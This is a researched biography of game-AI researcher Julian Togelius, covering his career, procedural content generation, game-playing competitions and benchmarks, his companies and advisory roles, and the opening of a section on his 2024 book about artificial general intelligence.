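# Julian Togelius: career, research on games, and writing on artificial general intelligence

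## Education and university career

Julian Togelius is a Swedish computer scientist, born and raised in Malmö, who works on artificial intelligence and video games. Researchers and game developers know him mostly for his methods for generating game levels and for two textbooks. The general public may know him from *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short book published by MIT Press in 2024, in which he argues that the concept of artificial general intelligence is confused. As of early December 2026, he is a professor at New York University (NYU) and is about to move to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden.

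Accounts of Togelius's work use several technical terms. Game AI is the use of AI techniques to play games, control their characters, study their players or help design new games. Procedural content generation (PCG) means making game content, such as levels, maps or rules, by algorithm instead of by hand. In a survey of the field, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues count as content everything that affects play except the game engine and the behaviour of non-player characters (those controlled by the computer). An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by repeatedly keeping the best of a set of candidates and varying them at random. The formula or test that scores each candidate is called the fitness function. Player modelling uses data to predict how a player will behave or feel in a game.

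### From philosophy to games

At school Togelius hated mathematics and dreamed of becoming an author, according to the University of Skövde's *New AI Professor to Boost the Game Development in Skövde* (2024). He took a BA in theoretical philosophy at Lund University, where he also studied computer science and psychology. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where he later worked, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Julian Togelius* both date the degree to 2002, though some biographies give 2001.

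In a 2020 essay directed mainly against the debate over superintelligence, Togelius explained why he had left philosophy. He had studied philosophy and psychology to find out what intelligence is and how it relates to consciousness, but reading and writing philosophy gave him no way forward on those questions, and he gradually came to think that he "needed to build minds in order to understand them". He added that the same questions still drive him, joking that he builds AI that generates Super Mario Bros levels and then argues that this helps us understand how the mind works. He was looking back over nearly two decades and may have tidied the story, but the introduction to his 2007 doctoral thesis already shows the same preoccupation.

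Togelius took an MSc in evolutionary and adaptive systems at the University of Sussex in 2003 and got a doctoral place at the University of Essex in 2004. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) still wonders how he got the place, as he was far less prepared than the best applicants he now interviews. At first he wanted to work with robots, controlled by software that would learn from its mistakes by an evolutionary process and grow more complex and more generally intelligent. But a robot had to attempt each task thousands of times, he explained in NYU Tandon's *Teaching Computers To Be More Creative Than Humans*, so a simple experiment could take days even if nothing broke. The robot's behaviour also changed as its batteries ran down or its motors warmed up. Better robots would have cost more and had more parts that could fail. He called himself "too ambitious and impatient for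 that" and turned to video games.

He submitted his thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, in September 2007; his supervisor was Simon Lucas. Togelius (2007) doubts that anyone understands intelligence well enough to write an intelligent program directly, and puts more hope in systems that learn to be intelligent. Games could serve as a testing ground for learning algorithms, and the algorithms could make games more entertaining. He also wanted to study the conditions under which complex general intelligence can evolve, which was the aim closest to his old questions.

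Most of the experiments used a simple car-racing simulator, in which evolutionary algorithms tuned neural networks that drove the cars. In one set, Togelius and Lucas evolved drivers in stages until they could handle many tracks, then evolved them further on a single track. These specialists scored higher on their own track than drivers evolved there from the start, which on some tracks could not get round at all. Another set combined player modelling with procedural content generation. Togelius modelled how a particular person drove, evolved a controller to imitate that driving, and then evolved new tracks for it, using measures of entertainment as the fitness function.

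Togelius returned to robotics once, with a radio-controlled model car. Evolution favours drivers that exploit weaknesses in a simulation, and such drivers fail on a real car. Togelius and his co-authors therefore evolved their drivers against several models of the car at once, each learned by a different algorithm, so that the weaknesses cancelled out. The thesis also reports that racing several populations of drivers with different control architectures against each other produced better drivers than using a single population. Unexpectedly, the architectures that learned faster ended up less fit.

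### Lugano and Copenhagen

Togelius did his postdoctoral work at IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, Switzerland, which specialises in machine learning. His co-authors there included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network pioneer and one of the institute's leading figures. Much of the work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Ontogenetic and Phylogenetic Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Togelius, Schaul and colleagues complained that nobody knew which of the usual test problems best measured an algorithm's capacity for real-world tasks, or which kinds of algorithm suited which kinds of problem. They proposed a set of dimensions for comparing algorithms and problems. Togelius was already working on games too, and with Schmidhuber and two others he wrote *Super Mario Evolution* (2009), on evolving programs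 that play a version of Super Mario Bros.

By then he was moving away from the institute's main subject. In a February 2009 blog post, Togelius (2009) reckoned that he understood only three out of five questions on Yahoo's list of key challenges in machine learning. A few weeks later he described himself as an inventor of algorithms and toy applications rather than a scientist or an engineer, and named the Disney character Gyro Gearloose as his role model. On 25 May, he announced in the post *Moving to ITU* that he had resigned from IDSIA. A grant from the Danish Research Council for Technology and Production would let him join the Center for Computer Games Research at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) on 1 August 2009.

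He gave two reasons. He had been longing to move home to Malmö, which is just across the strait from Copenhagen. He also thought he had more good ideas about applying existing methods to games and game design than about inventing new methods, partly because the games field was younger and had more left to discover.

Togelius was an assistant professor at the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, and later an associate professor there, according to *Julian Togelius*, the biography on the website of his textbook *Artificial Intelligence and Games*. His doctoral students at ITU included Noor Shaker, who worked on player-driven procedural content generation and later co-edited a textbook with him, and Antonios Liapis, who studied design tools in which a person and an algorithm share the work.

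### New York

In *New York, New York*, Togelius (2014) announced on 22 October 2014 that he would join NYU's Polytechnic School of Engineering (now the NYU Tandon School of Engineering) in January 2015 as an associate professor of computer science and engineering. He had spent five and a half years in Copenhagen and had no complaints about it, but thought it was time for something new. He planned to continue working on procedural content generation (PCG), player modelling and general video game playing (building one program that can play many games, including unfamiliar ones).

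He runs the Game Innovation Lab there. According to Malmö University's *Pioneer in game development appointed honorary doctor*, by 2025 he had led it for more than ten years, part of that time with Andy Nealen as co-director. The lab then had five full-time and four part-time doctoral students.

Togelius was editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Games* from 2018 to 2021. The journal had started in 2009 under a longer title that limited it to computational intelligence and AI. He explained in NYU Tandon's *Julian Togelius Named Editor of Prestigious IEEE Journal on Games and AI* that under the new name it would also take papers on other subjects, including graphics, human-computer interaction, educational games and virtual reality. The IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society gave him its Outstanding Early Career Award for 2020, which NYU Tandon (2020) announced that January.

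The IEEE made Togelius a Fellow in December 2024 for contributions to procedural content generation and to AI in video games. NYU Tandon announced this in *Farshad Khorrami, Julian Togelius named as IEEE Fellows*. No more than one in a thousand IEEE members can become Fellows in any year.

Two other appointments renewed his ties to Sweden. In September 2024 he began a year as visiting professor at the University of Skövde, in a town with a cluster of game studios, though he did most of the work from New York. His task was to start AI research that both the university and the studios could use. In an October 2014 blog post, he had discussed why academics and game companies so rarely work together on AI. He wrote that studios guard their code and data and seldom plan far ahead, while universities reward publication and give no credit for turning a prototype into something that fits a game engine.

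In 2025, Malmö University awarded Togelius an honorary doctorate from its Faculty of Technology and Society, after almost a decade of joint projects and supervision with its game lab. Togelius recalled that when he started, many people thought AI for computer games was frivolous. The university credited him with more than 25,000 citations and an h-index of 80, meaning that 80 of his publications have at least 80 citations each.

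NYU Tandon listed Togelius as an associate professor when he became an IEEE Fellow, and again in *Unity Forms AI Council to Accelerate Product Innovation*, a notice about an advisory body that the game-engine company Unity set up in September 2025. The University of Skövde called him both "Professor" and "Associate Professor" on the same page in 2024, but NYU is the better authority on its own staff. In November 2025, NYU Tandon held an event for newly promoted staff. Its *2025 Faculty Recognition* (2025) lists three new full professors, and he is not among them, though the list may be incomplete.

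Togelius was most likely promoted to full professor between late September 2025 and April 2026, and probably before the end of 2025. The earliest evidence is a copy of his home page from mid-December 2025, where he calls himself "Professor of Computer Science". This is weak evidence alone, since American academics of every rank go by "professor". But Chalmers University of Technology gave him the same title when it announced his guest lecture of 7 April 2026 (*Playing Smart*, 2026), and later announcements also use it.

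### The move to Chalmers

On 10 September 2026, the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP, 2026) announced that Chalmers had recruited Togelius. Funding for the recruitment totals 80 million Swedish kronor, with 50 million from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation and 30 million from Chalmers. The foundation is supporting a wider effort to bring leading researchers from abroad to Swedish universities.

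The package will let Togelius build a new research group with both junior and senior members. This fits what he told Malmö University the year before, that Sweden has plenty of good ideas and smart people but lacks the volume of the United States. He said groundbreaking work often needs a critical mass, with a proper team at every level from students to professors.

By 10 November 2026, Togelius was going through several hundred applications for doctoral and postdoctoral places, to hire a handful of people at first and more soon after. In a blog post that day, *Advice for young researchers*, he also considered what a doctorate is for now that an AI agent can turn a prompt into a fairly solid if boring paper. He worries about what he calls "understanding debt", in which researchers hand so much to their agents that they no longer follow what is going on and make worse decisions as a result.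 He has half-finished projects of this kind himself and expects never to publish them because he is not ready to put in the work of understanding them. He thinks technical PhD programmes will come to resemble art schools, with less weight on craft and more on a student's taste in questions.

In that post, he still described himself as moving to a new university. WASP had said that he would arrive at the end of the year and remain a professor at NYU until then. So as of early December 2026, he still works for NYU, and there is no sign that he has started at Chalmers.

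## Research on games and the textbooks

Togelius's research includes making games with algorithms and using games to test what algorithms can do. He has long thought that the two belong together, because a program that invents games needs some way of playing them to tell whether they are any good.

### Search-based procedural content generation

*Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (2011), by Togelius, Yannakakis, Kenneth Stanley of the University of Central Florida and Cameron Browne of Imperial College London, named and provided a framework for research that several groups had begun separately. Browne's Ludi system had already evolved rules for board games.

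Two approaches to PCG are simpler than the search-based one. A constructive algorithm builds a level once, using only steps that cannot break it. A generate-and-test algorithm builds a level, checks it (for example, for a path from the entrance to the exit), and tries again if the check fails. Search-based PCG also generates and tests, but it grades each candidate instead of passing or failing it, and uses the grades to decide what to try next. It usually does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the good candidates by changing them at random (mutation) or mixing parts of several (recombination).

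Someone must first decide how to encode the content. The survey uses a maze as its example. The most direct encoding lists what is in every cell, but a maze of 100 by 100 cells then needs 10,000 numbers, more than many search algorithms can handle. A single number could instead serve as the seed for a random maze generator, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated mazes, so searching would be no better than guessing. In a good encoding, a small change to the code usually makes a small change to the maze and to its score, a property the survey calls locality. The survey expects the best results from something between the two extremes, such as a list of walls or of desired properties like the number of rooms. Some interesting mazes may then have no code at all, and there is no simple way to find out which.

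The score can come from three places:

- Direct evaluation calculates it from the content itself, for example from the number of paths to the exit. The formula may come from a designer's theory or from data on players.
- Simulation-based evaluation has a program play the content and scores what happens. Togelius and Schmidhuber used it in 2008 to evolve the rules of small grid games. A learning program tried each game, and games that it could learn after some time scored well, while trivial and impossible ones scored badly.
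- Interactive evaluation relies on people as they play. The game can ask them questions, which interrupts play, or record things like how long they use a weapon, which gives noisy data.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a short platform level has three gaps and is encoded as their widths in tiles. The designer wants a test player to fail half the time. The player misses 5% of two-tile gaps, 10% of three-tile gaps, 20% of four-tile gaps and 40% of five-tile gaps, and must clear all three gaps in the level to succeed. A level's score is the distance between its failure rate and the 50% target, so lower is better. In each generation, the algorithm keeps the best two levels and makes one mutated copy of each.

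| Stage | Gap widths | Failure rate | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2, 3 | 19% | 31 |
| Start | 3, 4, 3 | 35% | 15 |
| Start | 5, 5, 4 | 71% | 21 |
| Start | 5, 5, 5 | 78% | 28 |
| Generation 1, copy of 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 4 | 42% | 8 |
| Generation 1, copy of 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 62% | 12 |
| Generation 2, copy of 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 49% | 1 |
| Generation 2, copy of 5, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 5 | 71% | 21 |

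Both copies in the first generation score better than their parents and replace them. In the second generation, one mutation makes its copy worse, but the other brings its copy within a point of the target.

The winning level is also dull, with three identical gaps, because the score ignores variety. Scoring levels well is difficult in real projects too. Togelius and his co-authors noted in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) that evolution was still the dominant approach in academic PCG research, but that judging a level often requires playing it, and that writing code to judge it is often even harder. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) similarly says that search offers designers far more control than constructive methods but is often computationally expensive and may need a carefully designed fitness function.

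Search is also not guaranteed to finish on time or to find anything good. Some systems in the 2011 survey took days to run, while others took less than a second. The method therefore suits content made before a game ships, when a designer can still reject it, or optional items like weapons, which a player can drop.

### Modelling the player

People differ in what they find hard and what they enjoy, but the illustration uses one test player to represent everyone. Experience-driven PCG accounts for these differences by scoring content with a model of how players will experience it. Togelius developed the approach with Georgios Yannakakis, who specialised in learning such models from questionnaires. Yannakakis had trained as an engineer in Crete and received a doctorate in informatics from Edinburgh in 2006. He had been at the IT University of Copenhagen since 2007, and Togelius joined him there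 in 2009. A Danish research grant supported their work on the 2011 survey, and they kept working together after Yannakakis moved to the University of Malta in 2012.

They set out the framework in *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2011). Games were their main example, but they thought the method could also adapt other kinds of software to their users. An early study with Chris Pedersen shows how it works. People played variants of a Super Mario Bros clone on a web page while the game recorded how they played, and they filled in a questionnaire. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict six reactions (fun, challenge, frustration, predictability, anxiety and boredom) from a player's style and a few numbers describing the level, mainly the number, size and placement of its gaps. The trained networks can score an unplayed level for a particular player, so the cautious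 beginner and the impatient expert in the illustration above would get different gaps.

The models are only as good as the measurements they are based on. In the survey, Togelius and colleagues conceded that any estimate of how much a piece of content adds to "fun" would rest on conflicting assumptions. A competition they helped to run gave another reason for caution, as Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013) report in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012*. Each human player tried a tutorial level, two competing generators received a record of how it went, and the player then chose between the levels they produced. Of the six teams in 2010, those that used optimisation to adapt levels to playing style finished at the bottom. Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, won with a simple program that made several passes along the level, adding one type of item each time.

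The 2012 winners, from National Taiwan Normal University, did use data on the player. Their program measured how much a person interacted with coins, enemies and blocks, and alternated between types of zone accordingly. Tailoring a level to its player can therefore help, but these results give little support for elaborate methods.

### The textbooks

According to the 2011 survey, PCG still had no textbook. Togelius helped fill that gap with *Procedural Content Generation in Games* (2016), which he wrote and edited with Noor Shaker and Mark Nelson, a researcher on automated game design. The book teaches the main families of methods to students and developers who want to build their own generators. In the tenth chapter, *The experience-driven perspective*, Shaker, Togelius and Yannakakis explain how to collect data about players, build a model from it and use that model in the evaluation function.

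*Artificial Intelligence and Games* (2018, second edition 2025), by Yannakakis and Togelius, is a university textbook on the whole field, covering the use of AI to play games, generate their content and model their players. The two authors also started a summer school on the same subjects in 2018.

### Games as tests of intelligence

*Playing Smart* (2019), a short MIT Press book for general readers, discusses what games can teach us about intelligence. One of its main arguments is that games are good tests of intelligence. Togelius had argued this earlier in a talk that became a chapter, *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), which he called "equal parts propaganda and science fiction". At that time he still used "artificial general intelligence" to name a goal worth pursuing, but he criticized the term in his 2024 book.

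The argument starts from the claim that intelligence involves acting as well as recognising things, so a test of it needs an environment in which a program can act. Video games are cheaper than the robots that Togelius had given up on, and can often run much faster than real time. They also require many abilities at once. A player of Super Mario Bros has to react quickly, plan a route, weigh risks against rewards, and predict how enemies will move and where a jump will end. Togelius also thinks that part of the fun of a game lies in learning it, which would make a well-designed game a good test of learning.

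In 2009, Togelius and Sergey Karakovskiy launched the Mario AI competition, in which programs played Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source Mario clone. Every 40 milliseconds, a program received a 22-by-22 grid describing the area around Mario and chose one of 16 actions. The organisers ran each entry on 40 generated levels and scored it by how far it got.

Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won, clearing every level. His program used A*, a standard search algorithm that tries the most promising sequences of moves first. It calculated where each possible move would take Mario and followed the best plan, often jumping from the last pixel of a platform. Several of the 15 entries used evolution or neural networks, but none came close to matching his program. Togelius told Business Insider, in *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'*, that the organisers were "a bit dismayed" because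 they had expected the problem to last longer.

Baumgarten's program did not use learning. It could look ahead quickly and accurately in an exact copy of the game, so it didn't need most of the skills that a human player needs. The organisers responded in 2010 by adding dead ends, which forced programs to turn back and left plain A* with too many paths to check in time. None of the nine entries cleared every level that year. The winner, REALM, used evolved rules to choose its general behaviour but still used A* to carry it out.

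### Why the games had to be unseen

Harder levels did not address a more basic objection, which Togelius calls game specificity. A program can keep improving at one game without gaining any wider ability. In *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), he and his co-authors pointed out that Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, could not play even checkers without retraining. Togelius had seen the same problem in a car-racing competition. Most of the leading early entries used neural networks evolved to keep the car on the track. Later, the best ones mostly used hand-written code for that and used learning only to memorise the track's shape, which was clever engineering but had little to do with intelligence.

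Togelius proposed testing programs on games that the programs' designers had never seen. He drew on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as, roughly, average performance over all possible problems. Nobody can test a program on all of them, but a varied set of unfamiliar games is a start. He and several colleagues launched the General Video Game AI competition on this principle in 2014.

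Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *General Video Game AI*. The games are simple and two-dimensional, in the style of early arcade games. The organisers write them in a compact description language, so new ones are easy to add. Each contest uses ten secret games with five levels each, and ranks the entries on each game by how often they win, then by score and speed. Programs cannot read the rules, but in the planning contests they have 40 milliseconds per decision to try out moves in a copy of the current game state and choose one.

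Search methods did well again. The first winner, OLETS, searched a tree of possible moves. YOLOBOT then won four of the next seven single-player contests by selecting from several specialised methods for each game. Selecting a suitable method is a broader skill than playing one game well, although YOLOBOT's programmers had supplied the methods.

Programs did far worse when they could not try out moves in advance. The 2018 learning contest drew only two entries, and their scores were hardly better than those of a program that moved at random. A sample program based on deep reinforcement learning scored 61.5 on one test level that closely resembled a training level, but −1 and 0.3 on the game's other two test levels. OLETS, which could still look ahead, scored 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1 on the same three levels. The sample is small, with only three games, but the reinforcement learning program had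 clearly learned one level without learning how to play the game in general.

### Language models as designers and players

A competition that uses unseen games needs a steady supply of new ones. Togelius hoped algorithms would provide them, but nobody entered the contest for generating game rules that the organisers opened in 2017.

Language models have made this look more practical. In *Mortar* (2026), Nasir, Togelius and colleagues use one inside an evolutionary search to write and vary game mechanics in code, keeping good examples of many different kinds. They score each game by simulation, as Cheng (2026) explains in *PlayCraft*, a paper on a related system. Agents of known strength play the game, from tree-search programs with large and small search budgets down to one that does nothing. A game scores well if the agents finish in the expected order, which suggests it rewards skill.

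*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), with Togelius as senior author, adapted the competition's 118 games for language models to play. At each step, the model gets a map made of text characters, the rules in plain English, its position and the available actions, but it has no memory of earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won about 10% of its games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels.

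The researchers then ran nine models on six of the games, with five attempts at each of five levels. The table gives the win rates of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model overall, and DeepSeek-r3.2, which did best on the human-made Sokoban levels. It also includes OLETS and a program trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) for comparison.

| Game | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 | OLETS | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
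| Aliens | 80% | 28% | 100% | 64% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Escape | 96% | 60% | 68% | 12% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 68% | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| Sokoban, human-made levels | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Zelda | 76% | 64% | 76% | 8% |

In NYU Tandon's 2026 interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said of language models, "They absolutely suck. All of them." That fits the results on Boulderdash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap the player for good. None of the nine models won it even once. But his remark is too sweeping for the results as a whole, because Gemini 3 Flash matched or beat OLETS on four of the six games even though it could not try out moves first. Li and colleagues also found that giving models a history of earlier steps did not significantly improve their performance, which suggests that missing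 memory does not explain the failures.

In a 2026 position paper, Togelius and several colleagues proposed a harder test, in which a program should be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on them and in about as much playing time as a person needs. Popular Science, in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, quotes them as calling this a challenge "that we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". They argue that reinforcement learning needs far too much practice. According to NYU Tandon's summary, *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they also think language models have no good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play. When such models succeed at a well-known game, it is often because engineers have built tools around them for that game.

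Newer models have weakened part of this case. Cheng collects results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which plays from images of the screen. It completed 9 of 36 tasks in League of Legends and 9 of 20 in Minecraft. On a set of minigames, it passed 9% in real time but 75% when the game paused between decisions, so many of its failures there were due to slowness. But League of Legends and Minecraft are among the most written-about games, so success at them is weak evidence of ability at unfamiliar ones.

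Cheng's own experiment bears more directly on learning. An AI agent rewrote ten simple games to reward practice, and player agents then attempted them repeatedly, keeping notes on what they learned. At the highest of three intelligence settings, the agents improved from early to late attempts by an average of 21.9 percentage points more in the rewritten games than in the originals. At the lowest setting, the difference was 2.7 points. This suggests that capable models can now learn from a handful of attempts at an unfamiliar version of a game. But Cheng's games paused while the model was thinking, and each attempt lasted at most a minute, whereas a commercial game can take a person tens of hours.

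## Companies and advisory work

Togelius co-founded modl.ai, a Danish company that sells automated game testing. Studios pay people to play unfinished games and look for faults, and a program that can find its way through an unfamiliar game is useful for this work. He has also held roles at an oil-industry software company and an AI trading lab, and he advises the game-engine company Unity.

### modl.ai

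Togelius founded modl.ai with Christoffer Holmgård, Benedikte Mikkelsen, Lars Henriksen, Georgios Yannakakis and Sebastian Risi. PCGamesInsider.biz gives the founding year as 2017, but Holmgård, the chief executive, says it was 2018.

Holmgård had studied psychology and helped the Danish armed forces select people for jobs such as fighter pilot. He then ran an independent game studio, Die Gute Fabrik, for almost a decade. He told the newsletter warmintro that he got to know Yannakakis, Risi and Togelius while doing a doctorate at the IT University of Copenhagen, and that his dissertation was about testing games automatically. He later did postdoctoral research at NYU. The company therefore grew out of academic connections. The University of Malta also claims it as a spin-out, through Yannakakis, in *modl.ai spin out startup from the institute of digital games* (2022).

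Togelius became research director. According to his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, he led research and development projects and was involved in strategy and fundraising. He kept his post at NYU, while Holmgård left academia once the company had its first investment.

modl.ai has raised about €10 million in two rounds, according to Tech.eu's *Modl.Ai*. Most of it came from an €8.5 million round that the company announced in November 2022 in *modl.ai closes €8.5m Funding for AI Engine to Unleash Bots*. Griffin Gaming Partners, a venture fund that invests only in games, led the round with M12, Microsoft's venture fund. Rendered.vc, PreSeed Ventures and Transistormedia also took part.

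At that time, modl.ai was selling an "AI Engine" that worked with the main commercial game engines. Its bots would test and balance games, and could also play against or alongside people. By 2026, the company had narrowed its pitch to finding bugs, and its software no longer had to connect to a game's code.

A studio uploads a build, a version of the game that is ready to run. A tester then writes tasks in ordinary language, such as opening the inventory or finishing the tutorial. The tester can spell out each step and the expected result, or just ask the software to explore. AI agents play the build by reading the screen and simulating button presses, and they record video, logs and performance data. Other AI programs search these recordings for crashes, missing graphics, broken menus, slowdowns and "softlocks", in which the game keeps running but the player can no longer progress.

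Developers receive a pass or fail for each task and a report on each fault, with a description, images or video, and a severity score. In one of the company's examples, the game's shop shows a placeholder picture instead of the real item. Studios can also have the tests start automatically as part of their build process.

This work draws on Togelius's years of research on game playing, particularly the simulation-based evaluation of game levels, and on player modelling. Holmgård described collecting data on how people behave in games and using it to produce artificial players that behave like them. Human-like play matters most for balancing, because a level that a perfect player finds easy may be too hard for everyone else. A bot looking for crashes has less need to play like a person and may find more of them by doing things few people would try.

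An agent that tests games does not always need to play them well. Togelius's complaint that language models are terrible at video games is about winning unfamiliar ones, while many routine tests only check that a menu opens or a shop displays the right picture. But to find bugs in later levels, an agent must play well enough to reach them.

Human testers still choose what to test, define what should happen, and decide which reports describe real faults and which of those to fix first. The faults that modl.ai lists are technical, so people are probably still better at judging whether a game is confusing, unfair or dull.

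Some specialists doubt that agents should do the routine checking. Andrew Fray, a consultant on automated game testing, argued in *Creating test automation feedback loops with agents and GameDriver* (AI and Games Conference, 2026) that conventional test scripts are still faster, more specific and more accountable. A script repeats the same actions each time, so a failure is easier to trace. Fray would have coding agents help write the scripts instead. He makes his living from test automation, but his objection is reasonable for tests that a studio runs many times a day.

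As of late 2026, modl.ai is still in business, but Tech.eu lists no new investment since 2022 and rates the company as overdue for another funding round. It could be funding itself from sales, or investors may have lost interest. The company also has new competitors. Roblox, a platform where users build and share games, announced its own testing agent in September 2026, as Takahashi reported in *Roblox shows off Playtest Agent for Roblox devs to test games* (2026). On the same day, *Ramen Aura automates Unity and Unreal Engine playtesting* (Daws, 2026) covered Ramen's development agent, which tests games made with the two leading engines.

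### OriGen.AI

Togelius has also been a scientific adviser to OriGen.AI, which makes software for the oil and gas industry. Ruben Rodriguez Torrado, who founded and runs the company, is reportedly a former doctoral student of Togelius's, though this is unconfirmed.

Oil companies use simulations to predict how a reservoir will behave. The simulator divides the rock into a grid, sometimes with millions of cells, and calculates how fluids move through it over time. Nobody can see the rock directly, so engineers must guess many of its properties. They run the simulation with different guesses and keep those that match the wells' past production, a process called history matching. According to NVIDIA, this takes many runs, and each run of a detailed model requires a lot of computation.

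A learned model, or surrogate, can replace most of those runs. Engineers run the full simulator on a limited set of cases, then train a neural network to predict its results from the same inputs. The network can then estimate the outcome of a new case without calculating every step. Spieler (2025), in slides for NVIDIA, outlines this approach at OriGen.AI, which uses detailed simulations as "seed" cases for training. A surrogate can be badly wrong about a reservoir unlike those in its training set, so engineers still need the slow simulator to check important results.

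According to Microsoft, whose cloud service OriGen.AI uses, the company also generates realistic geological formations and helps customers find ones that match their data. This resembles search-based procedural content generation, with rock formations in place of game levels and agreement with the customer's data as the fitness function.

### Nof1 and its trading test

Nof1 is an AI research lab, founded by Jay Azhang, that trains models for financial markets. A December 2025 copy of Togelius's home page lists him as its Head of AI. He and Azhang also co-wrote *ProFiT*, a paper on searching for trading programs, which appeared at an evolutionary computation conference in 2026. *Trading Strategy Optimization via Textual Gradient* (2026) cites the paper.

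The lab is best known for Alpha Arena, a public test in which language models trade with real money. The extent of Togelius's involvement is not known, but the idea is close to his work on games as tests of intelligence. Nof1 wanted a test that models could not pass by memorising answers, and a live market always presents new situations. Unlike most games, a market also cannot be replayed thousands of times, and every mistake costs money.

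The first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling and use leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put down. Every two or three minutes, each model received the same kind of prompt, containing prices, trading indicators and the state of its account, but no news. It could buy, sell short, hold or close a position. For each trade, it had to state its confidence and the prices at which it would take profit or cut losses.

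One trade in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows how much leverage magnified the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth roughly $67,000. It kept to its plan through 443 consecutive prompts, until the price reached its target of $111,000 almost 16 hours later. The price had risen less than 3%, but Claude earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. If the price had instead fallen by 1.5%, to the level at which Claude planned to sell, Claude would have lost about 10% of the account.

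Claude still finished the season with a heavy loss. Only two models made money, Qwen3-Max with a gain of 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 with a gain of 5%. GPT-5 did worst, losing 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The balances Azhang shared, published in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, put GPT-5's loss at 59%, and the figures for the other losing models also vary.

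A second round, Season 1.5, started on 20 November 2025 and used tokens that track American technology shares. Eight models each traded under four conditions, including one with strict limits on losses and one in which they could see how their rivals were doing. Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both rounds. Grok 4.20 did best. Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 when models could see how their rivals were doing, while Grok made 158.

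The main weakness of the test is that a few weeks of leveraged trading cannot separate skill from luck. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) wrote a program that traded the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar leverage and frequency. Partway through the first season, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, he found that random trading would match the best model's profit about 10% of the time. If six independent traders each have a 10% chance of such a profit, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Most of the gains then disappeared, and Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than chance.

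Nof1 acknowledged the short duration, the small samples and the possible bias from its prompt. It had also found that trivial changes in the prompt's wording altered how the models traded, so even the differences in their trading styles may partly reflect the prompt. The results give some reason not to entrust savings to the models of late 2025, but they are weak evidence of which of those models was the best trader and no evidence about newer ones.

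In May 2026, SUI Group, a listed company that holds cryptocurrency, announced that it had co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1, including $3 million of its own money. The company argued that the experiments had confirmed Nof1's thesis that models need purpose-built training to trade well. But the experiments tested only general-purpose models, so they cannot show that specially trained ones would do better. Nof1 plans to test its own models in Season 2 and then launch a trading platform for consumers. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026.

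### The Unity AI Council

Unity makes one of the most widely used game engines, the software on which developers build their games. On 25 September 2025, Unity (2025) announced an AI Council that would bring outside experts together with its product managers to speed up and improve its work on AI. The first two members were Togelius and Jia Li, co-founder and president of the AI company LiveX AI, and Unity expected to add more within months. The council's stated purpose is product development, not safety or ethics oversight. In NYU Tandon's notice, Togelius said AI was opening up "huge opportunities for game development" and that Unity was well placed to use them.

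### His roles in late 2026

Togelius's biographies list different roles, and some are out of date. Of these roles, he most likely still held his seat on Unity's advisory board in late 2026, since a biography that gives his new rank of full professor also includes it. He co-founded modl.ai, but the latest evidence that he was its research director and that he advised OriGen.AI dates from September 2025, so either role may have ended since.

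His position at Nof1 is less certain. The title of Head of AI comes from his own home page, and SUI Group did not name him when it praised the lab's leadership in May 2026. The paper with Azhang is evidence of a working relationship but does not show that he still had the job at the end of the year.

Togelius has had commercial interests in AI since at least 2018, as both a founder and an adviser, though the size of any shareholdings or fees is unknown. These interests are relevant to readers of his arguments against regulating AI models, but they are not evidence of why he holds those views.

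## The book on artificial general intelligence and his views on AI risk

MIT Press published Togelius's *Artificial General Intelligence* on 24 September 2024. He had started it about two years earlier and spent much of a sabbatical on it. He wanted it to reach as many readers as possible. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025), he recommends it as short and non-technical enough to give to friends or parents.

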